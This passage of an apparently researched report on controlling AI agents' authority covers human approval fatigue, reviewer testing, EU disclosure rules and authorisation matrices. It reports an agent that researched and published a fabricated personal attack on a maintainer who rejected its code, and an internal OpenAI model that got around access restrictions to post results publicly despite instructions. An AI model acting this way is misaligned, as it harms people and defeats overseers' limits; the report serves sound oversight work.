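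Anthropic has a commercial interest in its result, since users who approve less can run the agent for longer. Its testers also had none of their own code at risk. Still, the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

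Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better when the screen showed them more information, though they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% with the linked log, against 91.7% with the short prompt). The groups were small, the analysis was exploratory, and the advantage of the linked log over the plain one could be due to chance. Still, the gap between the short prompt and either log suggests that how well the same reviewer checks requests depends on what the company shows her. An insurer that asked only whether a person approves each action would miss this difference.

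Letting people write their own rules did not solve the problem in Yan's study. A second group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Yan extended recruitment for this group alone, which weakens the comparison with the others. Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so a company would learn little by asking its reviewers how confident they feel.

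### Formal and real authority

Even a reviewer who reads every request carefully may not control the decision. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over decisions in practice. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, summarises their argument that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who knows less than her adviser will often do best to follow the advice, and the more often she does, the less her right to refuse matters. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that an AI system can gain real authority this way if it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even though managers keep the final sign-off.

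Suppose the retailer's service agent no longer closes accounts by itself but asks a manager to choose. It reports suspicious returns and offers either to close the account today or to freeze it for 30 days and then close it. She reads both options and picks the freeze. Her approval is genuine, but the agent had already decided that the customer would lose the account, because it didn't offer to leave it open.

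Agents offer such choices often. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to ask for approval. A choice between two ways of writing a program is usually harmless, and the user can propose a third. A busy manager with a queue of suspected frauds may be less likely to look beyond the options the agent offers.

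Some of this real authority may lie outside the company. Park compared a model before and after its vendor trained it towards values such as safety and honesty, and found that the trained version was much less likely to change a recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to do so. If such a model draws up the options, the vendor's priorities help determine what the manager sees.

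### How a company can test its reviewers

Defenders of human approval could reply that a company can find out whether its reviewers are checking the agent's decisions by measuring how often they override the agent, how long they take, and how many errors remain in the decisions they approve.

Override rates are the easiest of these measures to collect, but they are hard to interpret alone. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If 3% of the prompts were for bad commands, reviewers who rejected exactly those commands would approve 97%, but so would reviewers who rejected 3% at random. The rate for plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to read, which makes the low rejection rate for single commands look more like habit.

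A manager who approves a fraud case in two seconds cannot have read it, but a longer review time does not prove that the review worked. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers spent longer on the plain log than on the linked one, yet approved a larger share of harmful requests when using the plain log.

To estimate how often the manager approves a mistake, the company can have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved decisions. If she finds five mistakes in 100, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. She should see the original evidence without the agent's summary or its list of options. If she often reaches a different decision from the manager, the agent's framing may be influencing the manager's decisions.

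A company can test a reviewer by planting bad requests among the real ones. In this invented example, the retailer requires a manager to approve each of the agent's 600 account closures a year, and adds 48 planted requests to close the accounts of honest customers. Approving a planted request has no effect. If the manager rejects 12 of the 48, her catch rate is 25%. If 60 of the agent's real requests are also mistaken, she would stop about 15 and let 45 through. At a catch rate of 75%, she would stop about 45 and let 15 through. The planted requests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and some should come at the end of a long shift.

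Fewer prompts might improve the results. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three stages for doing this, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules approve low-risk ones, and a person sees only what remains. The framework sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. This sorting is the weak point, because an action wrongly treated as low-risk never reaches a person.

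### What to record about each decision

The inbox case and the experiments suggest recording four facts about every decision an agent takes alone. The example in the table is also invented.

| Fact | Meaning | Example: a wrongly closed account |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether staff can undo the decision, and until when | Staff can reopen the account for 30 days, after which the system erases it |
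| People affected | Everyone who bears the consequences | The customer and two relatives who share the account |
| Value | What the organisation or others lose if a wrong decision stands | $400 a year in purchases |
| Time until a person sees it | The delay before someone who can undo the decision looks at it | 12 days, when the customer complains |

People and value need separate entries because a decision can do a little harm to many people or a lot to one. Reversibility and delay have to be read together. Yue's emails were probably recoverable because she noticed the deletion at once. If she had been on a six-week holiday, Gmail would have erased the emails in the trash before she returned. Likewise, if the retailer's staff first look at a closure after 31 days, they can no longer undo it.

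The delay also determines how many unseen decisions build up. The agent closes about 50 accounts a month. If staff review closures once a month, an average of 25 are waiting at any time. At $400 in yearly purchases per account, those are worth $10,000 a year. With a weekly review, about six are waiting, worth $2,400 a year. These averages assume that the agent closes accounts at a steady pace, which it may not do. OpenClaw removed hundreds of emails even though its user was watching, so the retailer would also need an hourly limit on closures, just as it needs a daily limit on refunds.

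The record should not depend on what the agent reports about itself. Hossain and colleagues use separate software that logs the commands the agent issues and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. When evidence is missing, their system returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. The retailer could likewise enter "unknown" under reversibility for its closures if nobody has tested whether staff can reopen an account. When a manager approves a closure, the log should also keep what she saw on the screen, which options the agent offered her and how long she took.

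## Publication without review: an agent's attack on a software maintainer and the EU's review exception

An agent can also harm people through what it publishes, even if it never spends money or deletes anything. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

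Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It gets about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes how people using AI coding tools had swamped the project with poor contributions. The maintainers responded by requiring that any new code involve a person who understands the change.

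An agent called MJ Rathbun then proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib on GitHub, where its developers work on the code. The maintainers had reserved that task for beginners learning to contribute, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, as Willison noted at the time.

The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented some made-up details as fact. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

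About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars withdrew the article.

### The operator's role

Public records show what the agent's account did. According to Shambaugh, it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person is therefore unlikely to have done everything by hand, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to retaliate.

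Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software and had told it to set up a website and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack and claimed not to have read the post before it was published. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding text suggests that the operator left out a "not".

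The operator also released the file that defines the agent's personality, which contains instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when right. Its one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but this rule did not prevent the attack. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down first appeared.

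Shambaugh, the target of the attack, could not verify the statement and had no logs of the operator's messages. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) lists the case under a title that includes the word "allegedly".

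Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little, because harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That may be true for a victim, but the explanation would matter to an insurer. If the agent acted alone, anyone who runs a similar agent with similar settings could face the same kind of claim without wishing anyone harm. If the operator ordered the attack, how often such losses occur depends on how many operators want to attack someone, and liability insurers usually refuse to pay for harm that the insured intended.

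If the operator's statement is true, the agent did not exceed its authority to publish. The operator had told it to blog, set almost no limits on the subject, and asked it not to check first.

### A ban on publishing that did not hold

An agent can also publish when its instructions forbid it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public research benchmark. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model got around restrictions that should have blocked outside access and posted its results there.

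The model was granted no authority to publish, but its effective authority included a public website. OpenAI had tried to block access in addition to giving the instruction. A company that writes "may not publish" in its authorisation matrix therefore still needs to test whether the agent can reach a public site.

### How publication differs from payment

When the retailer's service agent pays a $60 refund, the retailer knows it can lose at most $60 on that payment. A reply to a review has no face value, so the retailer can't cap the possible loss in dollars. But it can limit how many replies the agent posts, where it posts them and what they may discuss.

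Deletion also only partly undoes publication. Ars Technica took its article down, but a copy remains in a web archive, and readers may have quoted or saved the original. Shambaugh worries that a future employer will ask a chatbot about him and receive a summary based on the agent's post, though he gives no example of this happening. Still, the false quotations in the Ars Technica article show how quickly a second AI tool can add errors to a story about the first.

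The harm also depends on who reads a text and whom it is about. Shambaugh was unusually well placed to defend himself. He knew the author was an AI agent, he had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to write a response the same day. A plumber who was the subject of a similar post might not learn of it until he had lost customers.

### Defamation, confidential information and misleading advertising

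Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact made to a third party that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or business. In US law the claimant usually also has to show some fault, such as carelessness. Shambaugh calls the agent's post defamatory. A court might treat the post's remarks about his insecurity as opinion, which US law generally protects, so a claim would probably have to rest on the details the agent made up.

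The retailer's agent could defame someone in far fewer words. Suppose a customer writes in a review that her parcel never arrived, and the agent replies, "You signed for this parcel and have made false claims before." If the agent has confused her with another customer, the retailer has publicly and falsely accused her of fraud. The retailer would probably be liable for the reply, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's statements.

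Courts have only begun to deal with defamation by AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the founder of a gun-rights group had sued Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge found that the journalist, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

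This ruling would give the retailer little protection. Shoppers would see the agent's accusation under the retailer's own name, probably without a warning that it might be false. In the Walters case, the only reader was a journalist, who checked the claim.

The service agent could also reveal confidential information in a public reply, because it has access to the order records it needs to decide on refunds. If a customer complains anonymously about a late parcel, the reply might name her and mention that she ordered a pregnancy test. Such a reply could be true and still break privacy law or a promise of confidentiality. The retailer could prevent this by having a second agent with no access to order records reply to reviews, though its replies would be less specific.

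A reply can also mislead shoppers about a product. If the agent calls a jacket waterproof when it only resists light rain, a regulator might consider the reply misleading advertising, since people read reviews before they buy. Disclosing that an AI system wrote the reply would not make the claim true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) similarly state that labelling deepfakes, which are realistic but false AI-generated images, audio or video, does not make misleading advertising lawful.

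### The review exception in Article 50(4)

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article still allows an organisation to publish unreviewed text with a label.

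The European Commission's non-binding guidelines set a fairly high standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and check the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, nor is a review by another AI system or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. Many of the quick approvals in the experiments on permission prompts would probably fail this standard.

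Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants organisations to make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility, for example by listing them in a website's legal information.

The exception also lapses, and the duty to disclose returns, if an AI system changes the substance of the text after a person has approved it, for example when an agent revises an approved article just before posting it. A company could prevent this by calculating a hash of the approved text and having its software refuse to publish any text with a different hash. AP2 uses the same method to protect a shopping cart.

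Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed only one transparency duty, the Article 50(2) requirement that providers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with that requirement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay does not extend to the other transparency duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

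The Act can also apply to a retailer outside the EU that directs its content at EU readers. Most of the service agent's replies would still fall outside Article 50(4). The Commission counts text as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, which excludes private letters and emails. A public reply such as "Sorry about the delay" counts as published, but it does not inform the public about anything. Advertisements and product descriptions are normally outside the rule too, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A reply that tells parents a car seat is safe for newborns might therefore need a label or a proper review.

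Article 50(1) may affect the retailer more. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The rule covers AI bots on social media and agents that manage correspondence, so it probably covers an agent that answers reviewers directly. The duty falls on the system's provider, which would be the retailer if it built the agent in-house and ran it under its own name.

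Replies to customers also need no disclosure if employees have properly reviewed them, send them themselves, and are the customer's main contact. The retailer's original drafting aid could qualify for this exception, but an agent that posts the same words by itself could not.

### Measuring authority to publish

Article 50(4) only determines whether someone must label a text, which is too narrow for measuring exposure. A false accusation against a customer could fall outside the article and still cost the company more than any other reply that year. We propose four measures of an agent's authority to publish, which are not an established standard.

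| Measure | What to record | The retailer's agent today |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Where the text appears and about how many people read it | 240 replies a month on the retailer's own site and 60 on an outside review site |
| Subject | What the agent may write about, and whether it may discuss identifiable people | Anything a reviewer raises |
| Delay before release | How long a person has to stop the text before outsiders can see it | None |
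| Share sampled | The percentage of published texts, picked at random, that a person later checks | 0% |

These measures would have rated MJ Rathbun's exposure as high before it wrote about Shambaugh. By the operator's account, the agent could post to the open internet about nearly anything or anyone, with no delay. The operator planned to follow its work by reading the blog, but each post would already be public by then.

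Suppose that each reply on the retailer's own site has about 200 readers and each reply on the outside site about 2,000 (all the figures for the retailer are invented). The 60 outside replies are only a fifth of the total but account for 120,000 of 168,000 monthly readings, or 71%. The retailer also depends on someone else to delete them. If it had time to check only 60 replies a month and knew nothing about their content, it should check the outside ones.

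Content is usually a better guide. Suppose that 210 of the 300 replies only thank or apologise to the customer, 60 describe a product, 20 discuss a customer's order or behaviour, and 10 concern health or safety. The most serious claims would probably arise from the last two groups, which total 30 replies. The table compares four rules for deciding which replies wait for a person to check them, assuming a proper check takes three minutes.

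| Rule | Posted at once | Held for a person | Checking time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold nothing, as now | 300 | 0 | None |
| Hold replies about customers, health or safety | 270 | 30 | 1.5 hours |
| Post only thanks and apologies that staff wrote in advance | 210 | 90 | 4.5 hours |
| Hold everything | 0 | 300 | 15 hours |

The second rule takes little time, but software has to recognise the 30 replies. It could search for names, order numbers and words such as "fraud" or "safe", but that would miss a reply like "We both know you received it", which accuses the customer of lying without using any word on the list. The third rule avoids this problem because the agent can post only a fixed set of texts immediately, and anything it writes itself has to wait for review. This takes three more hours a month, which seems worthwhile for most retailers.

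A delay helps only if someone checks the replies before they go out. If the retailer holds every reply for 24 hours and nobody opens the queue, the same accusations go out a day late. The retailer should therefore require someone to approve each reply, rather than release it when a timer runs out. Reviews rarely need an answer within the hour, so waiting does less harm here than it does with refunds.

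Sampling published replies can't stop a bad one, but it shows how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the retailer adopts the second rule and checks 10% of the 270 replies published without review each month, or 27. If five of the 270 are seriously wrong, the sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one, so in most months the staff would find none. Over a year at the same error rate, they would almost certainly find at least one, but the agent would have published about 60 by the end of that year.

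## Classifying agents for internal controls

A company's internal controls are the rules and checks that keep its staff and systems within what management has approved. To apply them to an AI agent, the company needs a record of what the agent may do. If the retailer keeps the refund limit in the payment system and the rule for closing accounts in the agent's prompt, while only a manager knows the rule for replies, nobody can see everything the agent is allowed to do. Published schemes for recording an agent's authority range from detailed tables to a single level or score, and the shorter ones omit much of what the retailer needs to know.

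### A matrix for one agent

FSI-AgentGov, a project on governing AI agents at financial firms, publishes a template called the *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)*. The template covers agents built with Microsoft's Copilot tools, but most of its fields would suit any agent.

This authorisation matrix is a whole document about a single agent, whereas an ordinary one has a row for each role. It begins with the agent's name and ID, a business owner, a technical owner, an approver from compliance or risk, and the dates of the last and next reviews. For each permitted action, the company records the system involved, the conditions that must hold first and the evidence to log. For each prohibited action, it records how software blocks the action and what alert follows an attempt. In the sample entry for financial transactions, the agent has no permission to use the payment connection.

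The template has five kinds of hard limits, which nobody can override: actions per minute, dollars per day, the business units the agent may serve, the hours it may work, and notifications per hour. Escalation triggers are events that send a case to a person, such as an attempt to execute an action, access to confidential data, low confidence or a breach of policy. The company also names a primary and a secondary reviewer, sets a deadline for their response, and states what happens if they miss it.

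The company assigns each agent to one of three zones, which the template does not define. Zone 3 agents need a matrix by default, and Zone 2 agents need one if they can start actions or access sensitive systems or data. The retailer's service agent pays refunds and reads order records, so it would need a matrix in Zone 2 or Zone 3.

The table gives this agent's values for the main fields. Of the limits in the table, the retailer has only the $200 limit today, and the others are invented.

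| Field | Refunds | Account closures | Replies to reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Payment system | Customer database | The retailer's own site and an outside review site |
| Condition | The order exists and nobody has refunded it | The account meets written fraud criteria | Staff wrote the text in advance |
| Hard limit | $200 per order, $10,000 a day, $150,000 a month | 2 an hour, 5 a day | 20 an hour |
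| Where software checks the limit | Payment system | Customer database | Publishing software |
| What goes to a person | Larger refunds, and all refunds once a total is reached | Accounts that several people share | Anything the agent writes itself |
| Evidence to log | Order number, amount, reason | Signs of fraud, time of closure | Text, time, site |

Most of the hard-limits row would be blank for the agent as it works today. A manager can see this gap at once in a table but may never notice it in a list of software permissions.

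The template's sample entries do not fit this agent well. They prohibit financial transactions outright and send every attempt to execute an action to a person, so a retailer that copied them could not use the agent to issue refunds. The template has a field for a daily dollar limit but none for a limit per payment or for the audience of a published text. Under its action categories, a public reply could also count as writing, executing or notifying, but the template automatically sends the case to a person only if the reply counts as executing.

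Before an agent goes live, the company has to try to break the agent's rules and confirm that the software blocks and logs each attempt. The retailer could ask the agent for a $201 refund. It should also send a $201 refund straight to the payment system with the agent's credentials, because the first test may show only that the model declined. A third test could attempt 51 refunds of $200 in one day, the last of which would exceed the $10,000 daily limit.

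### What an autonomy level leaves out

An autonomy level describes an agent much more briefly than a matrix does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks |
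| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs approval for a risky action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches and can stop the agent |

These levels help a company work out how many people it needs to supervise an agent. The retailer's agent is at level 5, because no one has to approve its refunds, closures or replies. The other two agents in the next table are also invented and also at level 5.

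| Level 5 agent | Largest payment | Customer accounts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracker | None | Cannot change them | Tells individual customers when their parcels will arrive |
| The retailer's service agent | $200 per order | Closes them | Replies publicly to reviews |
| Purchasing agent | $50,000 per order | Cannot change them | Sends orders to suppliers |

A company that recorded only the level would treat all three alike. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue that a single scale of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They treat delegated authority as one of three separate dimensions, along with how long an agent's goals and credentials persist and how directly its actions affect the outside world.

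Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* avoids much of this problem by setting a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. The five kinds are reading data, writing (making a change that the agent can undo itself), sending messages outside the team, spending, and deleting. At L0, a person does everything. At L1 the agent only recommends or drafts, and at L2 a person approves each action. At L3 the agent acts within limits while a person handles exceptions, and at L4 a person only audits its work. The matrix is a guide for security teams, though other departments can use the same columns.

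One agent can operate at different levels for different tasks. In one of Zeltser's examples, an agent handles reports of security flaws from outside researchers. It reads at L4, labels reports at L3, replies to researchers at L2 and recommends payments at L1.

The retailer's agent would be at L4 for reading and sending, and at L3 for spending because of its $200 limit. A change counts as a write if the AI can undo it with the authority it already has, and as a delete if it can't. Only the retailer's staff can reopen an account, so closing one is a delete, at L4, even though Zeltser lists disabling an account as a write. The retailer could make it a write by letting the agent freeze and unfreeze accounts instead.

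Even L4 overstates the oversight here. It assumes that someone audits the agent's work, and the retailer's staff check none of its replies.

If an action belongs to two classes, the lower of their levels applies. A promise of a refund in a chat is both a message and a commitment to spend. Air Canada's chatbot could send messages freely but presumably had no authority over refunds, so under this rule any promise of a refund should have come from a person. Without software to enforce the rule, the chatbot would still have made the promise.

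Zeltser also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads. Where this is possible, costly actions should stay at L2 or below, or the company should set tighter limits on them. The retailer's agent faces this risk because it reads messages from strangers all day. Approving 2,000 refunds a month at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, so most retailers would probably choose tighter limits.

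### Multiplying ratings into a score

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) produces a single number. The Alliance, a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, has assessors rate a system on four dimensions and multiply the ratings:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact radius

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system acts without approval. Permissions cover what the system can read, write, run or delegate. Impact radius is the greatest harm one failure could plausibly cause.

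The paper describes a five-point scale but prints only three ratings, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It rates an agent that can change access rules in live systems at 3, 2, 3 and 3, and multiplies these ratings to get a score of 48. The correct product is 54, and no four ratings from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48. The same 48 appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the paper.

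The descriptions of the ratings leave room for judgement. The retailer's agent could reasonably receive either set of ratings in this table.

| Dimension | Lower rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 2: staff could take over its work | 3: it sits in the payment process |
| Autonomy | 2: it has a $200 limit per order | 3: nobody approves its closures or replies |
| Permissions | 2: it can make only a few kinds of change | 3: it can change live systems |
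| Impact radius | 2: mistakes cost money but do not threaten the business | 2: the same |
| Score | 16 | 54 |

One careful assessor could therefore score the agent 16 and another 54. The Cloud Security Alliance classes a very similar system, a support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules, as medium risk. But its paper does not state which scores count as low, medium or high, so neither score would determine the agent's tier.

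Multiplying the ratings is also hard to justify mathematically, because they are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. A system rated 3 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily one and a half times as bad. The labels 1, 2 and 5 would express the same order. The retailer's agent, rated 2 throughout, scores 16. A hospital's advisory tool that can only read data might get 3 for criticality and impact and 1 for autonomy and permissions, which gives a score of 9. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, the agent still scores 16 but the tool scores 25, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

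An insurer can multiply frequency by severity because both are real quantities, which a rating of autonomy is not.

The dimensions also overlap, because the Cloud Security Alliance defines impact radius as the harm possible given the autonomy and permissions the company has granted. Cutting permissions from 3 to 1 may therefore also lower impact from 3 to 1, which would divide the score by nine.

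The Cloud Security Alliance considers it useful that small improvements can greatly lower the total score, but this can mislead a company about its controls. Suppose the retailer starts requiring approval for refunds above $150, and only 1% of refunds are that large. If an assessor therefore lowers autonomy from 3 to 2, the score falls by a third, although 99% of refunds are handled as before.

The four separate ratings are more useful than their product. The Cloud Security Alliance itself recommends keeping each rating and the reasons for it, because two systems with the same score can have very different risks. The retailer could record the ratings without multiplying them.

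### Singapore's rules of thumb for limits and approval

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has no score and concentrates on limiting an agent in advance. It separates the range of actions available to an agent from its autonomy. Its scale for human involvement resembles that of Feng and colleagues but has four levels and omits the consultant role.

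IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and preparing a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to writing them as instructions in a prompt. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a store manager who may approve refunds of up to $1,000 could not authorise an agent to approve a refund of $2,000.

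The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything that users have chosen to check themselves. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this would require approval for all of the retailer's refunds and replies, or 2,300 approvals a month. But IMDA considers continuous human oversight impractical at scale, and elsewhere it suggests approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer would do better to use such a payment threshold and add the total limits.

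In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, set these boundaries for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairs to the connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The remaining 10%, which include security changes, are off limits to the agent.

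Dayos thus gives one agent three degrees of authority, which a single level for the whole agent could not represent. It puts requests for access in the first group and treats them as fully reversible. This is doubtful because, as Zeltser points out, withdrawing a permission does not undo what someone did while holding it. For example, an employee who wrongly gets access to payroll files for an hour could copy them in that time.

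IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and avoid giving reviewers long logs. This may be a mistake, since reviewers who saw short prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved more harmful requests than those who saw full logs. The framework has a better rule for when the approval process fails. The software should refuse an action if no supervisor is reachable or the company has no policy for it, so a $350 refund would wait until the manager returned from holiday.

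### Separating duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one person controls all of it. The employee who approves a payment, for example, should not also make it and keep the records. COSO, a US committee of accounting and auditing organisations, includes this principle in its 2013 framework for internal control. If a company is too small to separate the duties, the framework calls for other controls instead.

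COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies COSO's existing internal control framework to AI. It keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and sorts common uses of AI into eight types. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) gives its release date as 23 February. Deloitte, in *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, advises companies to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use and to how far the AI's output drives decisions or automated processes.

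On this advice, the retailer's original drafting aid would need little extra separation, because an employee decides on each refund and pays it. The refund agent needs much more, because it judges the claim, approves the refund, starts the payment and may also write the note that explains why. An employee with the same powers could issue refunds to her friends and invent reasons for them.

The retailer could leave the judgement to the agent and move the other duties elsewhere. The payment system would check the amount and the order against its own data, software outside the agent would keep the log, and someone in accounts would compare refunds with returned goods each week. A second AI agent could act as the approver, but this would not really separate the duties if both agents ran on the same model, as the manager and the shopkeeper did in Anthropic's shop.

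### From a written limit to an enforced one

A matrix describes authority but does not enforce it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an institution has authorised in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary and, outside it, either escalates the case to a person or does nothing.

They define the envelope D as the actions a, out of all the actions A available to the agent, that pass four tests:

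D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action has to pass every test. For a refund, the tests could be:

- σ (meaning): the customer is asking for her money back on this order.
- ε (evidence): the delivery record is up to date and comes from the carrier.
- π (procedure): the agent has checked for an earlier refund.
- ι (authority): the amount is no more than $200.

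A $60 refund based on an old delivery record would fail the second test and fall outside the envelope, even though the amount is well within the dollar limit.

In the paper's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the new flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. According to the text, the agent asks about an increase close to the cap. In the sample code, however, it acts alone up to $200 and escalates above that, so it never asks about the fare. A company therefore has to define the boundary explicitly, as this table does for the retailer's agent.

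| Action | Inside: the agent acts | Boundary: it asks | Outside: it escalates or does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Pays up to $200 if the records support the claim | Asks staff if the records conflict | Passes on claims above $200 and any claim after a total is reached |
| Suspected fraud | Freezes the account for 48 hours | Asks a manager whether to close it | Never erases an account |
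| Reply to a review | Posts a text that staff wrote in advance | Submits its own text for approval | Leaves accusations, health and safety to staff |

Software may only be able to estimate whether an action passes the tests. Armesto and Kolb would then require more confidence for more serious actions. The retailer might require 90% confidence for a $20 refund and 99% for freezing an account. But a model that gives a forged receipt a 99% chance of being real will still approve the refund, so a fixed rule is safer where one is possible.

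Actions that are each inside the envelope can also be wrong in combination. For example, an institution might let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Similarly, a shopper might split one purchase into several small orders to avoid approval. The software has to check previous actions as well as the proposed one.

Armesto and Kolb present a concept and a research agenda, not a system they have tested. Still, the main steps for the retailer are fairly clear:

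1. A manager writes the rule in plain language, including what happens at the boundary and outside it.
2. A developer turns each condition into a check that uses data the agent cannot change, such as the amount in the payment request.
3. The developer places the checks between the agent and the payment system, and removes every other route by which the agent could pay.
4. The software refuses the payment if a check fails or cannot run.
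5. Someone other than the developer tries to get forbidden payments through.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a stricter system in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director gives the payroll agent a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a maximum total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study includes no figures on how well the system works.

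### Owners, expiry dates and changes

A matrix goes out of date as soon as someone gives the agent a new tool, and many organisations have no written policy to update. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, 39% of respondents described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy.

The *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)* recommends reviewing Zone 3 agents every quarter and sends any change to the permitted or prohibited actions through formal change management. Zeltser makes one named person accountable for each row and ties the duty to that person's job, so a successor inherits it. Each row also has an expiry date. This is stronger than a review date if the software withdraws the permission on that day, because the agent then stops if someone forgets to renew the permission.

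Some events should reopen a decision before it expires. In Zeltser's sample matrix, an agent turns off unused firewall rules without approval. The first outage it causes is the signal to require approval again, and two quarters without trouble could justify more freedom. The retailer might require approval for all closures if staff have to reverse more than three in a month.

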